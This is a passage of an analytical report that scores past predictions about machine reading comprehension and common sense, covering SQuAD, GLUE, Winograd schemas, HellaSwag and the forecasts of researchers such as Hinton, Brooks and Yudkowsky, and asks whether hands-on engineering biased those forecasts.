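| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 14 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 |

When Rajpurkar and colleagues released SQuAD, their own program scored 51.0% and people scored 86.8% on a measure that gives partial credit. They called this a good challenge for future research but did not predict how long it would take. Systems from Microsoft and Alibaba passed the human score for exact matches in January 2018. *事前学習言語モデルの動向 / Survey of Pretrained Language Models* (Nishida, 2019) reports that BERT later scored 87.4 on exact matches, compared with 82.3 for people.

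A human score of 82.3 doesn't mean that people misread nearly one passage in five. It measures how often one person's answer matches another's word for word. If the reference answer is "gravity" and someone writes "under gravity", the exact-match score is 0. The partial-credit score, called F1, combines precision P, the share of the words given that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct words that were given:

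F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.

A system trained on 87,600 examples learns where the annotators usually start and end an answer. A person doing the task for the first time doesn't know this, so part of the system's lead came from following these conventions. The best systems passed people on F1 only in the autumn of 2018, about nine months after they did so on exact match.

GLUE combines nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its designers did not measure human performance until 2019, using people with brief training, and models passed that score within weeks. By then the team had already prepared a replacement, SuperGLUE, which kept the hardest tasks and added new ones. They said they expected significant progress on it to require substantial innovations in areas such as transfer learning and learning from unlabelled text.

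The SuperGLUE paper predicted in 2019 that significant progress on its benchmark would require substantive innovations in areas such as transfer and self-supervised learning. These were sensible areas to name, but most of the innovation had already happened. The best BERT-based system at the benchmark's release scored about 71.5, which was 18.3 points below the human score. Five months later Google's T5, a larger pretrained model, scored 88.9 and closed 95% of that gap. No system exceeded the human score until January 2021.

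### Shortcuts and harder versions

Critics objected that systems were passing these tests without understanding the text. In the best-known experiment, from 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences that resembled the question but didn't answer it. The average F1 score across 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%, so many systems were evidently looking for the sentence that shared the most words with the question.

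The second version of SQuAD, released in June 2018, added more than 50,000 questions that the passage doesn't answer. A system has to recognise these and decline to answer. A strong system that scored 86% on the first version scored 66% on the second. A BERT-based system passed the human score on the second version in March 2019, nine months after the dataset's release. Systems had taken longer to do this on the first version.

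Pretraining didn't remove all shortcuts. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested BERT after training it on one of the inference tasks in GLUE. They gave it pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", which share nearly all their words but mean different things. BERT usually labeled the second sentence as following from the first. When it didn't follow, BERT was right less than a fifth of the time, despite scoring high on the ordinary test.

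These experiments justify the conclusion that machines could read short passages by 2019 in a lenient sense but not in a strict one. But the experiments were poor evidence about how long the weakness would last. Anyone who extrapolated from the 2017 failures would have expected much slower progress than Bowman reports for pretrained systems.

### Expert answers on open problems

In January 2019 Sebastian Ruder, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), published *The 4 Biggest Open Problems in NLP*, which drew on answers he and his colleagues had collected from specialists for a 2018 workshop session in South Africa. The four problems were understanding language, handling languages with little data, reasoning about large or multiple documents, and choosing good datasets and evaluation methods.

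Ruder's experts named problems but no dates, so their answers can't be scored. Progress on those problems has been uneven. Models now routinely work through long collections of documents, but choosing datasets and evaluation methods has become harder because tests stop being useful so quickly.

### The scorecard

In the table, "too early" means that the predicted date came before the event, and "too late" means that it came after. Most of the dated predictions were too early, but the sample overrepresents project leaders, who need deadlines and publish them. Sceptics mostly described what machines couldn't yet do, rather than giving dates.

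| Prediction | Class | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2014: a system tells the story of a YouTube video by November 2019 | Dated, somewhat vague | Late 2023 to early 2024 | Too early by about 4 years |
| Marcus, 2014: a program answers questions about any video | Undated | 2024 on the lenient reading | Unscorable |
| Marcus, 2014: no machines like the one in *Her* before 2034 | Dated, vague | 2024 on the lenient reading | Too late by at least 10 years, or still open on the strict reading |
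| Todai team, 2013: high Center Test score by 2016 | Dated, vague | 57.1 in 2016; 91% on the successor exam in 2025 | Too early by up to 9 years |
| Todai team, 2013: pass the Todai exam in 2021 | Dated and checkable target | 2025 or 2026 | Too early by 3 or 4 years |
| Arai, 2016: the program won't make the deadline | Implied by ending the attempt | No pass by March 2022 | Right |
| Miyao and Inamura, 2013: elementary exams are harder for machines than Todai's | Undated ranking | The reverse | Unscorable, but the order was wrong |
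| Contest winners, 2016: 80% will need deeper reasoning | Undated claim about method | Language models passed 90% in 2019 | Unscorable |
| Clark, about 2016: Aristo can pass the fourth-grade exam in 2017 | Dated and checkable | Very probably still short in 2019 | Too early by at least 2 years |
| Etzioni, 2016: human-level AI at least 25 years away | Deadline 2041 | Open | Unscorable for now |
| Etzioni, 2019: nobody expected such progress a year earlier | Hindsight | 91.6% on eighth-grade text questions | Unscorable |
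| Designers of SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE: a lasting challenge | Implied, undated | Passed in 14 to 20 months | Unscorable |
| Ruder's experts, 2018: the main open problems | Undated | Mixed | Unscorable |

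## Scoring predictions about common sense

Sceptics made few dated forecasts about common sense, but one forecast included both a score and a deadline. In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the risks of AI, described a conference at which a panel of prominent AI researchers had mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He had asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. One panellist was "quite confident" that scores on Winograd schemas, where a recent result had been between 50% and 60%, would not reach 80% or 90% in that time, whatever techniques people used.

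### The Winograd forecast

The best-known Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. The designers planned to test programs on one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as picking the nearest noun gives the same answer for both sentences, so it would be right half the time, no better than guessing. People score about 95%.

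Two further rules were meant to keep out sentences with easier clues. The designers rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because pills can't be pregnant. They also rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

Yudkowsky did not name the forecaster or the conference. The best match is a meeting at Asilomar, California, whose programme appears in Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*. The meeting included a panel on creating human-level AI on January 7, 2017. Yudkowsky attended the meeting, and the panel included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, whom he remembered being present. In October 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that the forecaster had a year left, which roughly fits. According to Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), conference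 policy discouraged detailed accounts of who said what, which would explain the missing name. If this match is right, the deadline was about January 7, 2019.

The scores come from two histories of the test, *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). The main column below gives scores on the standard set of 273 sentences.

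| Date | System | Standard set | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Winner of the only contest ever held | 52.8% | 58.3% on the contest's 60 questions |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules plus web searches | 57.1% | |
| June 2018 | Fourteen language models combined | 63.7% | 70% on similar pronoun questions |
| **January 2019** | **Probable deadline** | | |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% | |
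| May 2019 | BERT with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% | 74.7% on the GLUE version |
| June 2019 | A larger pretrained system | | 89.0% on the GLUE version |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa trained on 40,000 similar sentences | 90.1% | |

The "recent result" of 50% to 60% was almost certainly the contest winner's 58.3%. The winner earned that score on ordinary pronoun questions from books and newspapers. The organisers had expected these questions to be easier than true schemas. On the standard set, the same method scored 52.8%, statistically no better than guessing.

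The forecast was right. By the deadline, the best score on the standard set was still more than 16 points below 80%, and the best score on the easier pronoun questions was 74%. Systems reached 80% about five months later on the GLUE version and about ten months later on the standard set.

Yudkowsky thought the forecaster might already be nervous in October 2017, because a breakthrough had followed within months of the panel. He cited a paper with scores of up to 70% as an example. This was probably work by Quan Liu and colleagues, who had also built the contest winner. They reached 70% that year, but only on 70 schemas they had picked because those schemas involved cause and effect. Progress on the full test was much slower than a reader would expect from that score.

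Past progress was also a poor guide to what came next. Between the contest and June 2018, the best score on the standard set rose by about six points a year. At that pace, it would have reached 80% in spring 2021, about a year and a half later than it did. Someone who made the panel's forecast from the same evidence, but with a three-year deadline, would have been wrong.

In June 2018, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (Anthony, 2018) asked members of the public on the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best score in the next contest. Their combined forecast was 88.7%, close to what systems achieved, but the question stayed open until May 2020, so the final figure may include hindsight. Metaculus ruled the result "Ambiguous", presumably because nobody held another contest.

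### Hinton's ten years

The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* reported on May 21, 2015, that Geoffrey Hinton expected computers to develop common sense within a decade. The deadline appears only in the reporter's words. The article quotes Hinton as saying "Basically, they'll have common sense" about a more sophisticated version of software that Google was just starting to develop. If the reporter summarised him correctly, the deadline was May 2025.

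Hinton based his prediction on Google's work on representing whole sentences as lists of numbers, which he called "thought vectors". He expected this to help with both conversation and reasoning. His general approach was right. Later systems stopped representing each sentence as a single vector, but they still calculate with vectors learned from text.

On the lenient reading, a machine has common sense if it answers everyday questions about as well as ordinary people do. GPT-4 largely met this standard by March 2023, so Hinton's forecast came true about two years before its deadline. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of what is likely to happen next in everyday scenes, compared with 95.6% for people.

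Hinton's prediction was too early on the strict reading, which also covers unfamiliar situations and misleading questions, because no system had met that standard by May 2025. SimpleBench has about 200 trick questions on everyday physical and social situations, many of which a person can answer by picturing the scene. A small group of people averaged 84% on it, while the best models that month scored between 50% and 60%.

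The gap has narrowed since. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on SimpleBench in November 2025, and models now carry out long practical tasks that would fail without much everyday knowledge. Yet in 2026 leading systems still translated the nurses who shared a men's world record as women. People make odd mistakes too, so a single one doesn't prove that a system lacks common sense. But nobody has shown that models are as dependable as people across the range of everyday life, so the strict ruling for December 2026 is "not shown".

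### What the sceptics put a date on

In a 2015 review, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two well-known sceptics, described commonsense reasoning as an area of very slow progress. They explained why they thought it was hard and which methods it might need, but they didn't predict when machines would have it, so the review can't be scored on timing.

In 2012 Davis, Hector Levesque and Leora Morgenstern, who designed the Winograd test together, predicted that "clever tricks" based on word order or other features of words would not work on it. In the 2020 review, Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Marcus, say that this prediction "has been falsified", at least for the original sentences. They add that in 2012 the three had not anticipated how subtle the word patterns found by neural networks would be.

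A 2019 experiment shows where the older approach failed. Arpit Sharma wrote a program that solved schemas by explicit logical reasoning. It solved 240 of 285 when a person supplied the background knowledge and translated each sentence into logical form, and only 120 when it had to use an automatic parser and a search engine. The reasoning worked well enough, but the program couldn't reliably turn sentences into logic or find the facts it needed. Pretraining offered a way to avoid both problems.

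Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy, made a similar argument in the New York Times in November 2018. The title of her essay, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, came from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who had wondered whether or when AI would break through that barrier. She argued that the systems of the time failed in unexpected ways and were open to attack because they did not understand the situations they dealt with. This was a fair description in 2018, but she did not predict when AI would break through the barrier, so the essay can't be scored as a forecast.

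Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, did give dates. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of predictions, mostly about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review it every New Year's Day for 32 years. Three of its entries concern conversation or understanding:

- A laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns: no earlier than 2023.
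- Deployed systems of the same kind: no earlier than 2025.
- A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of other people's in the way a six-year-old understands them: not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) colors a prediction's date green if he was right, red if the event came sooner than he said, and blue if he was too optimistic. A "no earlier than 2023" prediction turns green at the start of 2023 if the event hasn't happened by then.

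That rule favours cautious forecasts. If Brooks had written "no earlier than 2049" beside every entry, his card would have shown no errors until one of the listed events happened. He says he may eventually use a paler blue for events that still haven't happened years after their earliest date, which would partly correct this. Even so, a "no earlier than" date is only a lower limit, so it isn't directly comparable with a median forecast from the 2016 survey.

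In January 2021, Rodney Brooks reviewed his own predictions and judged that only one, which he called "hot headed", had been too pessimistic. He worried that he had been too optimistic about the rest. He had predicted no big milestones in AI for 2020 and saw none, and he classed GPT-3 among the year's "overhyped stupidities". He doubted that people would look back fondly on 2020's advances in thirty years. That judgement already looks poor, because ChatGPT grew directly out of GPT-3.

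ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022, a month before Brooks's earliest date for a laboratory demonstration. It could follow a conversation for a few thousand words but remembered nothing from one conversation to the next, so it hardly had long-term context. The first prediction was therefore right on any reasonable reading, and at worst a month too late. During 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that lasted between conversations, and Google released a model that could take in several hundred thousand words at once. On the lenient reading, these met the description of a deployed system about a year before Brooks thought possible. On the strict reading, which includes the part about repeated patterns, Brooks was right, because regular users in 2024 could easily recognise phrases that chatbots repeated.

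Brooks's prediction about a six-year-old's understanding stays open until 2050. Language models answer many questions about what other people know or believe, but Brooks asked for a robot with a "real idea" of such things and did not say how to tell whether a robot has one.

His later marking could be generous too. Another prediction was that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he ruled that it had arrived in 2023 as large language models. These are a product of deep learning, so a stricter judge would have left the prediction open.

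### Whether passing the test showed common sense

Levesque argued that a program matching people on Winograd schemas would have the everyday knowledge that people use to solve them. Once programs came close, the test's designers concluded that he had been wrong. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, write in their 2022 history that the challenge was plainly about common sense and easy to mark, but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning.

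The designers' main explanation is that they confused a task with one way of doing it. People seem to use knowledge about suitcases to work out what "it" means, and the designers assumed that a machine would have to do the same. A program trained on enough text may find another way, and resolving the pronoun doesn't guarantee that the program could pack a suitcase or follow a story about packing one.

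The test also covered little of everyday life. Davis wrote most of the schemas by hand at about three an hour, and many promising sentences failed because no natural wording worked for both versions. Only one schema deals with what one person knows about another's beliefs. None has a pronoun that refers to something the text never names, such as "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home."

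The designers also didn't ask programs to explain their answers, because they had no clear way to mark explanations. Later researchers found that models that chose the right noun often couldn't give, or even select, the right explanation.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues raised a separate objection, that the scores were inflated because the marking was too lenient, some sentences still contained clues to the answer, and others had leaked into the training text. One way to mark more strictly is to give credit only when a program solves both sentences in a pair. Guessing then scores 25% instead of 50%, and a program that gets 90% of single sentences right, with random mistakes, scores 81%. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for all three problems, performance dropped significantly.

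Paul Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that 37 of the 273 sentences can be solved using simple word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and roofs are repaired more often than trees. A program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. Word associations could therefore explain much of the progress before 2019, but not a score of 90%.

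Some test questions also leaked into training data, but the effect was limited. OpenAI found 132 of the Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training text. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 88% on the standard set without being trained specifically to answer pronoun questions, and it scored only 2.6 points lower on the sentences that had not leaked. GPT-3's performance also weakens the objection that systems succeeded because researchers had trained them for this one task. Elazar and colleagues had studied only systems trained that way.

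The designers had proposed the test as a replacement for the Turing test, and they changed their minds about its meaning only after programs did well on it. Someone who made a forecast in 2016 using their original definition could reasonably complain that they changed the standard after machines met it.

The reply is only partly fair, because other researchers raised the objection years before any program succeeded. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. That April, Eduard Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5% in May 2019. These critics didn't change their standard, and the designers admit that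 the critics were right.

The designers' newer standards are more useful for scoring. In 2020 Kocijan and colleagues objected that successful systems could not reliably answer simple questions about stories or everyday situations. Two years later they suggested testing whether a system could read a long document and answer open questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do all of these routinely. On the lenient reading, machines have therefore met both the original standard and its replacements, and the remaining disagreement is about what counts as "reliably".

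Even sceptics sometimes missed how quickly the test had stopped being useful as a warning. In early 2020, Oren Etzioni published a list of signs that general AI might be approaching. According to a summary, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, the list included limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas, even though the 90.1% score was already several months old.

### WinoGrande and HellaSwag

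Researchers responded to the rising scores with larger tests designed to avoid easy clues. WinoGrande, published in 2019 by Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, contains about 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers. To build a harder subset, the team trained many simple classifiers on a language model's numerical summaries of the sentences. They removed sentences that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right and repeated the process, which left about 12,000 sentences.

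People score 94% on the WinoGrande common-sense test, and the best system at its release scored 79.1%. A Google model trained on the test's example questions reached 96.1% in early 2022. GPT-4, which saw only five examples before answering, scored 87.5% a year later. Part of the Google model's advantage over GPT-4 probably comes from learning how the crowd workers who wrote the questions tended to write.

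WinoGrande is not clearly a better test of common sense than the one it replaced. Kocijan and colleagues consider many of its sentences flawed and far from Levesque's original rules. The first system also scored at about chance when trained only on the filtered sentences, and its developers suspected that it had done well on the full set by exploiting a hidden bias. A high score on WinoGrande is therefore weaker evidence of common sense than it appears.

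HellaSwag, published in May 2019 by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, tests whether a system can pick the right continuation of an everyday scene from four options. Language models wrote the wrong options, and the team kept those that other models misclassified but people did not. BERT scored 47% and people scored 95.6%.

Zellers and colleagues extrapolated the trend in accuracy as models used more computing power. They calculated that matching people would take about a billion hours of graphics processor time, or more than 100,000 years on a single processor, "unless algorithmic improvements are made". Within three months RoBERTa, which had the same basic design as BERT but far more training, scored 85%. GPT-4 came within 0.3 points of people less than four years after the test appeared. The estimate can't be scored as wrong, because it was conditional and named no year, but it would have misled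 anyone who used it to judge how soon models would match people.

Leading developers have largely stopped reporting these two scores for their newest models, so these figures are the most recent useful comparison. Scores on both tests are now too close to the ceiling to distinguish between strong models.

### The common-sense scorecard

The marks mean the same as in the previous scorecard.

| Prediction | Class | What happened | Mark |
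|---|---|---|---|
| Panel member, probably January 2017: Winograd scores won't reach 80–90% within two years | Dated and checkable | 63.7% at the deadline; 90.1% in November 2019 | Right, by about ten months |
| Metaculus users, 2018–2020: 88.7% at the next Winograd contest | Dated and checkable | No further contest | Unscorable |
| Hinton, 2015: computers have common sense within a decade | Dated, vague | 2023 on the lenient reading; not shown on the strict one | Right, or too early by at least 19 months |
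| Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012: tricks with words won't solve the schemas | Undated claim about method | Language models solved about 90% | Unscorable, but wrong about method |
| Hofstadter, 2011: clever techniques will solve the schemas without understanding | Undated | The designers now agree with him | Unscorable |
| Davis and Marcus, 2015: commonsense reasoning is very hard | Undated | Met on the lenient reading by 2023 | Unscorable |
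| Mitchell, 2018: AI has hit a barrier of meaning | Undated | As above | Unscorable |
| Brooks, 2018: no laboratory demonstration of a good conversational agent before 2023 | Dated, somewhat vague | ChatGPT in November 2022, without long-term context | Right, or too late by a month |
| Brooks, 2018: no deployed system of that kind before 2025 | Dated, somewhat vague | 2024 on the lenient reading | Too late by about a year, or right on the strict reading |
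| Brooks, 2018: no robot with a six-year-old's understanding of people before 2050 | Dated, vague | Open | Unscorable for now |
| HellaSwag team, 2019: a billion processor-hours to match people without better algorithms | Conditional, undated | GPT-4 within 0.3 points in March 2023 | Unscorable |

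## Whether hands-on engineering experience biased the forecasts

Many of the people on these scorecards built AI systems for a living, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in October 2017 that such work could make forecasts worse. He did so in the same essay that described the panel on Winograd schemas. He had read popular articles in which heads of AI laboratories explained why human-level AI was decades away, and they tended to give the same reasons: they didn't know how to build it with present methods, getting even current systems to work took long hours of frustrating adjustment, and they knew from daily use how stupid those systems could be.

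Yudkowsky objected that all of this describes the tools available at the time. He had asked people on Twitter how many years it takes for something the whole field can barely do to become something one student can do in a week, and the most common answer was five. He suspected that when these researchers said "decades", they were reporting how long it felt like the work would take with the tools they had.

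His evidence was thin. He inferred the researchers' reasoning partly from the fact that their articles made no allowance for better tools. He also relied on anecdotes, such as Wilbur Wright telling his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. The anecdote shows that a builder can make this mistake, but not how often builders do.

The hypothesis, applied to language, is that building and training AI systems caused researchers to forecast later dates than they otherwise would have, and that those dates were too late.

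### Two mechanisms and two rival views

Yudkowsky's argument contains two mechanisms, which would produce different patterns of error. One is that people may judge future progress by how hard the work is today. If so, those who train systems should predict advances later than they happen, while those who only study or criticise the systems should not share this error. The error should also be larger for longer-range forecasts, because tools have more time to improve.

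Seeing a system make silly mistakes every day may also lead someone to expect the mistakes to last. This bias should affect anyone who tests systems closely, whether or not they build them. Ernest Davis, who typed sentences about electricians into Google Translate, was as exposed to such mistakes as any engineer.

A rival view is that builders are too optimistic about their own methods. They choose a method because they believe in it, and they have to persuade funders and recruits. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites planning research that found managers estimate quite well how long projects will take, as long as they aren't directly involved.

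Practical knowledge may also improve forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala list conditions under which experts tend to judge well, including repeated tasks, problems they can break into parts and, above all, quick feedback. An engineer finds out within days whether a guess about the next training run was right, but may wait ten years to check a long-range forecast. Experience should therefore help most with short-term forecasts in a familiar area, which is where Brundage thought he had done best.

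| Explanation | Who errs most | Direction | Where the error should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | People who build and train systems | Too late | Long deadlines, and tasks that now take heavy engineering |
| Visible failure | Anyone who tests systems closely | Too late | Common sense and unusual inputs |
| Faith in one's own method | Builders | Too early | Their own projects and methods |
| Practical knowledge | People without it | Either | Short deadlines in a specialist's own area |

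### Seniority, citations and region in the surveys

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up how many years had passed since each respondent started a PhD and how often other researchers had cited their work. They then used a regression to estimate the separate effect of each characteristic on the logarithm of the respondent's median forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The coefficient for a North American undergraduate degree, compared with an Asian one, was 1.05, which corresponds to a wait about 2.9 times as long (e^1.05 ≈ 2.9).

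We calculated the ranges in the table from the published standard errors. For citations and seniority, the multiplier applies to a difference of one standard deviation.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Multiplies the wait by | 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More citations (log scale) | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.17 | 0.45 |
| More seniority | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.42 | 0.47 |
| European rather than Asian degree | 0.52 | 1.68 | 1.10 to 2.56 | 0.02 |
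| North American rather than Asian degree | 1.05 | 2.86 | 1.90 to 4.30 | under 0.001 |
| Fixed-probabilities version of the question | −0.34 | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.99 | 0.04 |

Neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates, but the seniority result (p = 0.47) doesn't prove that seniority has no effect. The range allows for a wait 42% longer for each standard deviation of seniority, so the survey rules out a very large delay but not a moderate one.

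The region in which someone studied mattered far more, and nobody has a good explanation. It probably has little to do with engineering, since many of the respondents with Asian degrees were working elsewhere by 2016. The groups differed widely on the broad question of when HLMI would arrive, with respondents who had North American degrees putting it 74 years away and those with Asian degrees 30. They nearly agreed about a concrete job, expecting the work of a retail salesperson to be automated in 10.6 and 10.2 years respectively.

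The 2023 survey gave similar results. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or citations on the dates respondents forecast for HLMI. Respondents with degrees from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. The charts for time in the field and citations each cover only a little over 200 of the roughly 1,700 people who answered the question.

These results are weak evidence against the hands-on hypothesis, mainly because seniority doesn't measure hands-on work. A professor with 25 years in the field may have gone ten years without training a model, while a second-year student may train one every day. If building systems did lead people to forecast later dates, a comparison by seniority could miss the effect or reverse it. The surveys may also have missed many hands-on engineers. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia. In 2023, the share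 of people working in industry was only 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, although companies were by then training the largest language models.

HLMI also covers far more than language, including surgery and every kind of manual work. It had not arrived by December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether groups that gave later dates were less accurate than the others.

The milestone forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but the survey has no comparison group of people who don't work on AI. If technical work made everyone pessimistic, the whole panel's forecasts should have been too late, but Alexander found errors in both directions across the 32 milestones. The language forecasts were somewhat too late under the lenient rulings, especially for question answering, but the published results don't link those forecasts to the kind of work respondents did.

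### Researchers' estimates of progress in their own subfields

One survey result does seem to fit the hypothesis. In 2016, some respondents said how long they had worked in their subfield and what share of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turned these answers into dates by assuming a constant pace. If a field covers a share p of the distance in y years, the remaining wait is

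y / p − y.

The median forecast wait, counted from 2020, was 24 years among the 69 people with less than ten years in their subfield and 86 years among the 38 people with ten years or more. The median was 142 years among the eight people with at least 20 years in their subfield.

The arithmetic can produce this apparently strong effect of experience even when nobody is biased. Suppose a field covers 2% of the distance in one decade and another 10% in the next. A veteran who saw both decades reports 12% in 20 years, which implies 147 more years. A colleague who arrived halfway through saw the field go from 2% to 12% in ten years, or about a tenth of the distance that was left, which implies only 88 more years. The two agree about the field's past progress and where it stands now, and the veteran's figure is higher only because it averages in the slow early years.

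Of the respondents, 67% said progress seemed to be speeding up. AI Impacts mentions real acceleration as one explanation, and also that newcomers may overrate recent progress. The regression on dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a further reason for doubt, because people who had been in research longer did not give clearly later dates when asked directly.

AI Impacts made the comparison because the economist Robin Hanson had been putting a similar question to senior researchers since 2012. Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, which he kept updating for years, asked people how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years. Three of the answers concern language:

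- In October 2013, Claire Cardie said that language processing had come 20% of the way to human level.
- In August 2014, Peter Norvig broadly agreed. He said that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable, but that deeper question answering still had far to go.
- In April 2016, Henry Kautz said 10%, with noticeable acceleration in the previous five years.

At a constant pace, Cardie's answer implies another 80 years, to 2093, and Kautz's implies another 180, to 2196. On the lenient reading, language models met most of this report's tests of reading and common sense by about 2023. If the field covered 20% of the distance by 2013 and the other 80% in the next ten years, its pace rose from one percentage point a year to eight.

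These experienced specialists were talking about their own work, but none of them gave a date. Hanson assumed a constant pace and concluded that AI as a whole probably had at least a century to go "at current rates of progress". Dates based on the specialists' answers would have been far too late, though their estimates of past progress may have been accurate. Kautz also noticed the acceleration that made the extrapolation fail, and someone who follows a field closely is well placed to notice such a change.

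### Experts and non-experts

For several years, the best-known evidence on expertise came from Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper. They compared 62 predictions of human-level AI that they believed came from experts with 33 from non-experts. The two groups looked almost the same, with somewhat more than a third of the predictions in each putting human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. If that comparison had been sound, technical knowledge would have seemed to make no difference to forecasts.

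Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison of experts with non-experts was unsound. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing how each person reached the prediction, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". Several people, including Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and attributed the mistake to miscommunication about what the data meant.

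AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts predictions made since 2000 by occupation and gives each group's median date for human-level AI. The median was 2031 for futurists and 2033 for people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with human-level ability across the board). It was 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else.

Neither mechanism fully explains why ordinary AI researchers' forecasts fell in the middle. Their forecasts were later than the futurists', as the hypothesis predicts, but 50 years earlier than those of people outside AI. The AGI researchers, many of whom also built systems, were almost as optimistic as the futurists.

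Selection could explain most of this, because people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. The data therefore can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the beliefs that led someone to choose it.

### The named forecasters by kind of work

The two scorecards contain ten predictions that can be scored. Most of the forecasters' jobs are public, so the predictions can be grouped by the kind of work each person did.

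A prediction that something will happen by a certain date can be wrong only if the date is too early, while a prediction that it won't happen before a certain date can be wrong only if the date is too late. The table therefore separates the two forms, using the lenient rulings.

| Kind of work | "By this date": made | Failed | "Not before this date": made | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led or worked on the project in question (Todai team, Arai, Clark) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
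| Developed neural networks (Hinton) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Built robots (Brooks) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Studied the mind and criticised AI (Marcus) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown (the Winograd panellist) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **5** | **2** |

People known to have built AI systems made eight of these predictions. Four were too early, one was too late and three were right. On the strict reading, five were too early and none was too late. This is the opposite of what Yudkowsky's argument would lead us to expect, and it fits the view that builders have too much faith in their own methods. Project teams set three dated goals for their own programs and missed all three.

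The sample is far too small to provide strong evidence. If early and late misses were equally likely, at least four of five misses would be early about 19% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because two of the early misses came from the same Japanese team. Counting each team or person once leaves three early misses and one late one, and at least three of four would be early by chance 31% of the time.

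Selection bias is a bigger problem than the small sample. Project leaders, unlike sceptics, have to publish deadlines, so the builders' early misses may reflect the kind of statement their jobs required. Brooks's marks also provide little evidence about language engineering, because he built robots.

The undated statements suggest that experience with a particular method mattered more than hands-on experience in general. Hinton and LeCun had spent decades on neural networks and expected them to master language. The winners of the Allen Institute's science contest had built programs around text search and thought that scoring 80% would require deeper reasoning. The Todai researchers, whose programs translated sentences into formulas, expected everyday knowledge to be the main obstacle. All of them had built systems, and each group reasoned from the strengths or limits of the methods it knew.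 Christopher Manning is an exception, because he worked on deep learning for language but doubted that it would bring dramatic gains.

HellaSwag is the clearest case of judging future progress by current tools. It calculated the processor time needed to match human performance, assuming that algorithms would not improve. But the team stated that assumption openly, which suggests they were at least aware that tools change.

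### Whose failures the pessimists had in mind

Bowman's findings give some support to the visible-failure mechanism. He uses the word "underclaiming" for statements that make AI systems sound less capable than they are. He found that researchers cited the failures of old systems and also drew strong conclusions from tests designed to make a system fail. If test writers keep only the questions that a given system gets wrong, that system will score zero however good it is, so the score is almost no evidence of its general ability.

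His figures show how quickly evidence of failure went out of date. The best 2017 system in Robin Jia and Percy Liang's experiment scored 81 on ordinary reading questions and 39 when they added distracting sentences. XLNet, from 2019, scored 89 and 69 on the same two tests, so the drop had shrunk from 42 points to 20. On a small set of Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model, DeBERTa, got 96% right.

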